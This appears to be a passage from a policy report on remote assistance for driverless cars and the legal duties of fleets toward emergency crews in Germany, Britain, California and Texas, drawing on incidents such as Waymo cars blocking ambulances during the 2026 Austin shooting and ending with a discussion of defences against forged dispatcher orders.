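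The concern is reasonable, since a helper who grew up with different road rules may misread an American scene. But the Austin mistake is weak evidence for it, because that helper was in Michigan and, by Waymo's account, only its overseas staff work without an American licence. Testing helpers on pictures of school buses taken in rain, in low sun and from a distance would reveal more about their ability than knowing which country issued their licence.

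The report also seems to exaggerate the danger of delay. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and argues that in an emergency "every second — or millisecond — counts". That is true when Tesla's operators are driving. The other companies' software is supposed to avoid collisions without waiting for a person, and the Austin car was standing still when it sent its query about the bus. Using helpers in the Philippines adds a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres.

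The office's best-supported complaint is about secrecy, since all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene. May Mobility said companies measure this differently, so the figures could be misleading. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them before a helper answers.

That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but not to publishing the number of answers the cars used, the share that changed what a car did, or the share that later proved wrong. Motional did release one figure, the share of its remote sessions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles. It was about 90 per cent in 2022 and has since fallen to about 6 per cent. This suggests the software has become better at going around obstacles, although it does not show whether the total number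 of sessions fell.

Shifts and breaks also vary by company. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's helpers work less than 8 hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Both arrangements may be safe, but the companies don't publish error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether helpers make more mistakes late in a long shift.

### Legal duties in Germany, Britain and the United States

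Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who must be able to deactivate it at any time and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle loses its radio connection, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

The German law also makes part of the American companies' claim a legal requirement. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. In Austin, such a rule would have raised the question of whether driving past a stopped school bus endangers people even when the sensors detect nobody in the way. Passing the bus should count as endangering people, because the sensors may not detect a child in time.

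Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duty on a licensed organisation, the operator, when a journey has no user in charge, meaning that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. The operator must take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. An authorised body is responsible for how the automated system drives, although one company can hold both roles. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations. In June 2025 the government expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

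A German supervisor's power to deactivate a vehicle helps when the vehicle is moving dangerously, but the San Francisco cars had already stopped and needed someone to get them moving. The British duty to respond to problems during a journey fits the blackout better, because an operator with too few helpers fails to meet it. How much the duty protects people will depend on whether the regulations require enough staff for a citywide emergency or only for an ordinary day.

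The United States has no federal standards for remote helpers. California requires companies to train them, as Zoox mentions in its letter. When announcing the report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for where helpers work, their qualifications, connection delay and what companies must report.

The reporting rules would probably do the most good, especially if they covered wrong answers and waiting times. Limits on location and delay would not have prevented the Austin mistake or the San Francisco backlog. The bill could address such backlogs by requiring each company to show, before adding cars, that it can clear the road if most of its cars in one city request help within the same few minutes.

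## Who may order a driverless car away: emergency scenes and the rules of 2026

A human driver blocking a fire engine will usually move when a firefighter shouts or points. A driverless car may not recognize either signal, and the people who can help it may be in another state. Since 1 July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send orders to driverless cars through the companies that run them.

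### Complaints since 2023

In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo permission for commercial service throughout the city. Its letter cited 911 calls about driverless cars that drove erratically or blocked lanes for minutes or hours, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The authority suspected that most such stops went unreported, because many happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about them.

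That August the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Complaints from the city's public safety officials led the state legislature to pass AB 1777 in 2024, the law on which the 2026 rules are based.

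In July 2023, police in Austin noticed that driverless cars struggled when officers directed traffic. Lieutenant William White told a city hearing in April 2026 that the cars complied more with traffic signals than with officers, according to the Austin Chronicle. In October 2025, a Waymo car drove into a fire scene there and backed over a hose. It was still stuck after the hose filled with pressurised water, and a fire official said this put firefighters at risk.

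### The Austin shooting

The first 911 call about a shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin came at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The gunman killed three people and injured 15 others, and also died. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route.

Waymo told CBS News Texas that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer had helped. The Witherite Law Group, whose founder has criticised Waymo, repeats that statement but describes a video in which the car inches forward without clearing the street. Both accounts could be accurate, because a car halfway through a U-turn is sideways across the road.

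An officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The officer then got in and drove the car into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the officer took over the car within 90 seconds of arriving.

A few minutes later, there was a second blockage in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances. Firefighters found four or five Waymo cars stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

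City officials said the first car's blockage of Nueces Street did not affect patient care or the overall response. Their statement did not cover the queue at Guadalupe.

The cars did not follow hand signals, and Waymo was slow to close the area to its fleet. The traffic light at Guadalupe changed several times while the cars stood there, so obeying lights over officers cannot fully explain why they stayed put. The city expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet (305 metres) from a major emergency, a distance a car covers in 27 seconds at 25 mph (40 km/h). An ambulance service commander said Waymo's closed area was "significantly smaller".

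Waymo did not attend the April hearing. It said it had already given officials a confidential account of the event, including lessons learned and planned improvements. The public therefore cannot tell why the closed area was so small.

Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called blocking an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure" in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Adie Tomer, who studies transport at the Brookings Institution, told the Texas Tribune that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate than human drivers. That is a good reason to keep developing them, but crash statistics do not include ambulances that have to turn around. Austin had logged 248 reports of problems with driverless cars since 2023, though officials had not independently verified them. A fair comparison would also need data on how often human drivers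 obstruct emergency crews.

### NHTSA's letter

Similar incidents happened elsewhere. In June, DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a police officer in Nashville who moved another Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

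On 8 July NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars, describing a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they were rare "edge cases".

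In safety engineering, a system has a functional insufficiency when its design does not cope with a situation, which can make the system unsafe even if every part works as designed. A company therefore cannot rebut a claim of functional insufficiency by showing that nothing was broken, as Amazon tried to do after its drones hit the crane in Tolleson.

The letter promised meetings with developers by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that did not address significant safety concerns, but it did not order a recall or set a deadline for a correction. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported later that month that NHTSA had not opened an investigation and that Waymo had declined to comment. NHTSA does not appear to have published the results of the meetings. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, said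 it had begun work on performance standards and new safety guidance for automated vehicles.

In November Waymo recalled its software because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles and that Waymo had already installed an update. The update may not correct the opposite mistake at Guadalupe, where cars stayed put when officers wanted them to move.

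### What California requires

The duties to emergency crews appear in the state's Vehicle Code, published by FindLaw, and in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state adopted on 28 April 2026. The main duties began on 1 July:

| What the official does | Time limit | What the company must do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the company's emergency phone line | 30 seconds | Have a person with knowledge of the car's situation answer |
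| Uses the voice device on the car | 30 seconds | Connect the official to such a person |
| Orders cars to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | Send that direction to its fleet |
| Gives notice of wanting to send such orders | 30 business days | Explain how to send them |

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Waymo's helpers advise the software instead of driving, so to move the car as directed they would have to give it a new path and rely on it to follow that path.

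The 30-second limit addresses a failure seen during the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But a company that answers promptly can still take many minutes to move the car.

None of the limits covers how long a car takes to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, is stricter in tone, stating that cars already in a closed area must exit, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. Under the adopted text, however, a company meets the two-minute limit once it has sent the direction, even if its cars are still in the street.

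The statute places fewer duties on companies running goods trucks of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more. They must answer the emergency line and act on orders to avoid an area, but their trucks do not need the voice device or override access for emergency crews. The DMV may write separate rules for these trucks. It should probably do so soon, since a stopped truck blocks more of the road than a taxi and is harder to move.

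### One order, from dispatcher to car

Suppose a gas leak closes a street in a Californian city. An order to keep driverless cars away would go through these steps:

1. Well before the leak, the fire department tells the company that it wants to send such orders, and the company explains how.
2. At the scene, the officer in charge asks a dispatcher to close the area. Police officers and other first responders may also send the order themselves.
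3. The dispatcher identifies the place by address, junction or coordinates, and says how long the closure should last.
4. The company marks the area on its map and sends the direction to its cars. It has two minutes from receiving the message.
5. Cars heading for the area choose another route, and those inside look for a way out.
6. If a car cannot get out, a remote helper tries to guide it. If that fails, somebody has to drive it or tow it away.
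7. The area reopens when the time runs out, unless an official extends the closure.

The two minutes do not include the time before someone at the scene thinks to send the order. In Austin, the first car blocked Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first 911 call. If California's rule had applied there and a dispatcher had sent an order five minutes after the call, Waymo could have taken until the seventh minute to direct its fleet, leaving the car about a minute to turn away. At 25 mph, a car covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so a car well outside the area when the order arrives may be inside it before the company acts.

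Dispatchers could avoid much of this delay by sending the order when they dispatch the first ambulance to any major emergency, without waiting for a car to get in the way. They may also have to send it several times, because the law places the duty on each company separately. A city with four fleets needs four messages unless the companies accept a shared one.

### If the network is down or the exit is blocked

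The order normally reaches the car over a mobile network. California requires companies to use a redundant network and monitor the connection continuously. Companies must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades, but the state does not prescribe what it should do.

A car that has lost all contact cannot receive the order, and an official cannot reach the company through the car's voice device. Stopping at once would keep the car out of a closed area, but a network failure across a city would then leave hundreds of cars standing in the road. If the cars carried on normally, some might drive into an emergency scene. A reasonable compromise would be to have each car park out of traffic at the first safe place and treat cones, flares or a line of emergency vehicles on the way as a closed road. This relies on abilities that NHTSA found lacking in July, so emergency crews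 also need a way to move the car without a network.

Neither the statute nor the adopted rule covers a car whose exit is blocked. The DMV's announcement that such cars "must exit" could make matters worse if a company applied it too literally. The car that backed over a fire hose in Austin, for example, would have done less harm by staying still.

An order to leave should therefore never override the car's checks for people and obstacles. If the only way out crosses a hose or passes close to firefighters, the car should pull aside and stop, and the company should tell the officer in charge where it is. Officials can already ask remote staff to immobilise an individual car, but a standard "stay where you are" order for the whole area would save them from having to ask for each car separately.

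### Moving a car by hand

Natario (2026) reports in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that the officer in Austin got into the car and told the remote operator it needed to move. The officer could then drive it like an ordinary car. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas road safety campaign group, told the Texas Tribune that no such system had existed four years earlier.

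California calls this kind of control an override system. If a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it in an emergency to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them. The company must also give them a plan for dealing with its cars. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the plan must explain how to:

- recognise the car and approach it safely
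- tell whether it is driving itself
- immobilise it, if it has an override system
- find and disconnect its electrical power
- drive it or remove it safely, with or without help from remote staff

Immobilising a car protects people working beside it, but leaves it in the way. Disconnecting the power makes sense after a crash or fire, when the car will need a tow truck anyway. If an undamaged car is blocking an ambulance, driving it away is much more useful.

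An officer may meet cars from several companies, each with its own instructions. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, collected the companies' plans and catalogued the situations emergency crews face. It led to one guide to handling driverless cars and another to recognising them. It also identified gaps in knowledge and policy, and its appendix covers the standards for such plans in 13 states and the EU.

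Preparation still varied by city in March 2026. San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and a quick-reference guide that covered how to handle unresponsive cars, contact the company and redirect cars away from a scene. Dallas was still working out its procedures.

Even a well-trained officer can move only one car at a time. At a minute and a half per car, one officer would need seven and a half minutes to clear five cars, and few officers at a mass shooting have that much time. Manual driving is a good last resort for one stuck car, but it cannot make up for closing too small an area or closing it too late.

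Cars without a steering wheel or pedals pose a further difficulty. California allows them if they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption, and the override duty applies only to cars that have an override system. An officer would have to rely on some other control in the car, a remote operator or a tow truck. A touchscreen control would not work if the car had lost power or its software had failed, but a mechanical release would still let firefighters push the car aside.

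### The Texas rules

Texas banned its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, so Austin could ask Waymo to keep its cars 1,000 feet from an emergency but could not require it. In 2025 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to obtain authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can investigate them and suspend or revoke their authorisation.

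To carry passengers, a company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law and must supply a plan for how emergency crews should interact with them. This requirement was due to begin at the end of May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) also describes stronger oversight of the fleets.

California and Texas both require a plan, but California also sets response times by law and lets officials choose the area that cars must leave. Texas appears to leave those details to the companies. This lets a company adapt its procedures to each city, but Austin's experience shows the weakness of relying on cooperation. Waymo used a smaller distance than the city had expected, and emergency crews found out during a mass shooting. A fixed response time would also give the Texas department a definite standard to enforce.

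Congress could limit the power of states and cities to regulate driverless cars. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set national safety standards and require companies to provide more data, but parts of it could restrict local regulation, according to the Austin Chronicle.

### Notices, permits and the freeway ban

Under the adopted rules, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company since 1 July. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee. In other cases, the officer must send copies to the company and the DMV.

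A notice carries no set penalty. The California Assembly Transportation Committee pointed out that a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence. Notices may still matter if the DMV uses them as evidence when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

The DMV has stronger power over permits. It can now limit a fleet's size, hours or roads without suspending the whole service. A company must also certify that it meets its duties to emergency crews before the DMV can renew its permit or approve an expansion.

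On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 as they held back traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

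It called them an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, and that the California halt to freeway rides was its second that year.

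Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem.

The ban is a better response than the voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet in 2023, because it removes the cars from the roads where they had failed and does not depend on the company's consent. It also deals with the danger at traffic breaks, which an order to avoid an area could not, because a break moves along the road with the patrol cars and a fixed boundary would soon be in the wrong place. The car's own software has to recognise that the police are telling it to stay back.

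### Measuring whether the rules work

California's new reports on stuck cars should help show how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews. Companies running a commercial service must file them every quarter, and the first should cover July to September 2026. For each stop, the company must report how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres.

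The reports omit any stop that ends without someone retrieving or driving the car. The cars at Guadalupe moved after responders contacted remote staff, so a similar queue in California might not appear in the reports.

The deployment rules also do not require companies to report regularly on how quickly they answer emergency calls or how long their cars take to leave a closed area. Fire departments could measure both themselves. A dispatcher could make test calls at different hours, including a busy Saturday night, and occasionally run a drill, timing it from the order until the last car leaves. Publishing the slowest results along with the averages would show whether the company has enough staff at the busiest times.

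### Forged and misused orders

A prankster, thief or attacker could also misuse a channel that lets outsiders move or stop vehicles. Someone posing as a dispatcher could close a street to every driverless car in a fleet, or immobilise a car on a railway crossing with passengers inside.

In California, officials may send an order by any commonly available means of communication, and the list of people who count as emergency officials is open-ended. This makes the system easy to use at a chaotic scene, but a company may have two minutes to act on a message from someone it has never dealt with. The rules require companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but let the companies choose the method.

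Companies can check who sent an order without much delay. When an agency first asks to send orders, the company can register it and issue a digital key. The agency's software then signs each message with the key, and the company rejects any message with an invalid signature. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, or an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again later. To check an order made by phone, the company can call the dispatch centre back on its known number. If that takes 45 seconds, the company still has 75 seconds to direct its fleet.

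How much proof a company needs before obeying an order should depend on the harm a false order could do. The company can act quickly on an order to avoid a street and verify it afterwards, because a forged one would cause detours. It should confirm an order to stop on a freeway before acting, because a forged one could cause a crash. The channel for these orders should not accept steering or acceleration commands.

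Limits on area help too. A circle 1,000 feet in radius covers about 0.3 square kilometres, but one with ten times the radius covers 29, roughly a quarter of San Francisco. Officials may need to close an area that large during a wildfire, so the company should not refuse such orders outright. It could ask a second person at the agency to approve them.

Genuine officials can also misuse the power. The statute defines an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services, but nobody has to approve an order beforehand. A police commander could use one to keep camera-equipped cars away from a protest. A log of who closed which area, for how long and why would let others review the decision. The deployment rules do not require routine reports of these orders, though the DMV can ask a company for information about its dealings with emergency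 crews.

Physical access to a car carries its own risk. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. If anyone in a reflective jacket could take the wheel, stealing a car would be almost as easy. Remote staff can check who is asking through the car's cameras, but not when the network is down. A physical key or code carried by fire crews would still work then, although somebody could steal or copy it. That risk is easier to accept than a weakness in the fleet channel, because a thief with a key has to reach each car in person, while one forged order could affect hundreds of cars at once.
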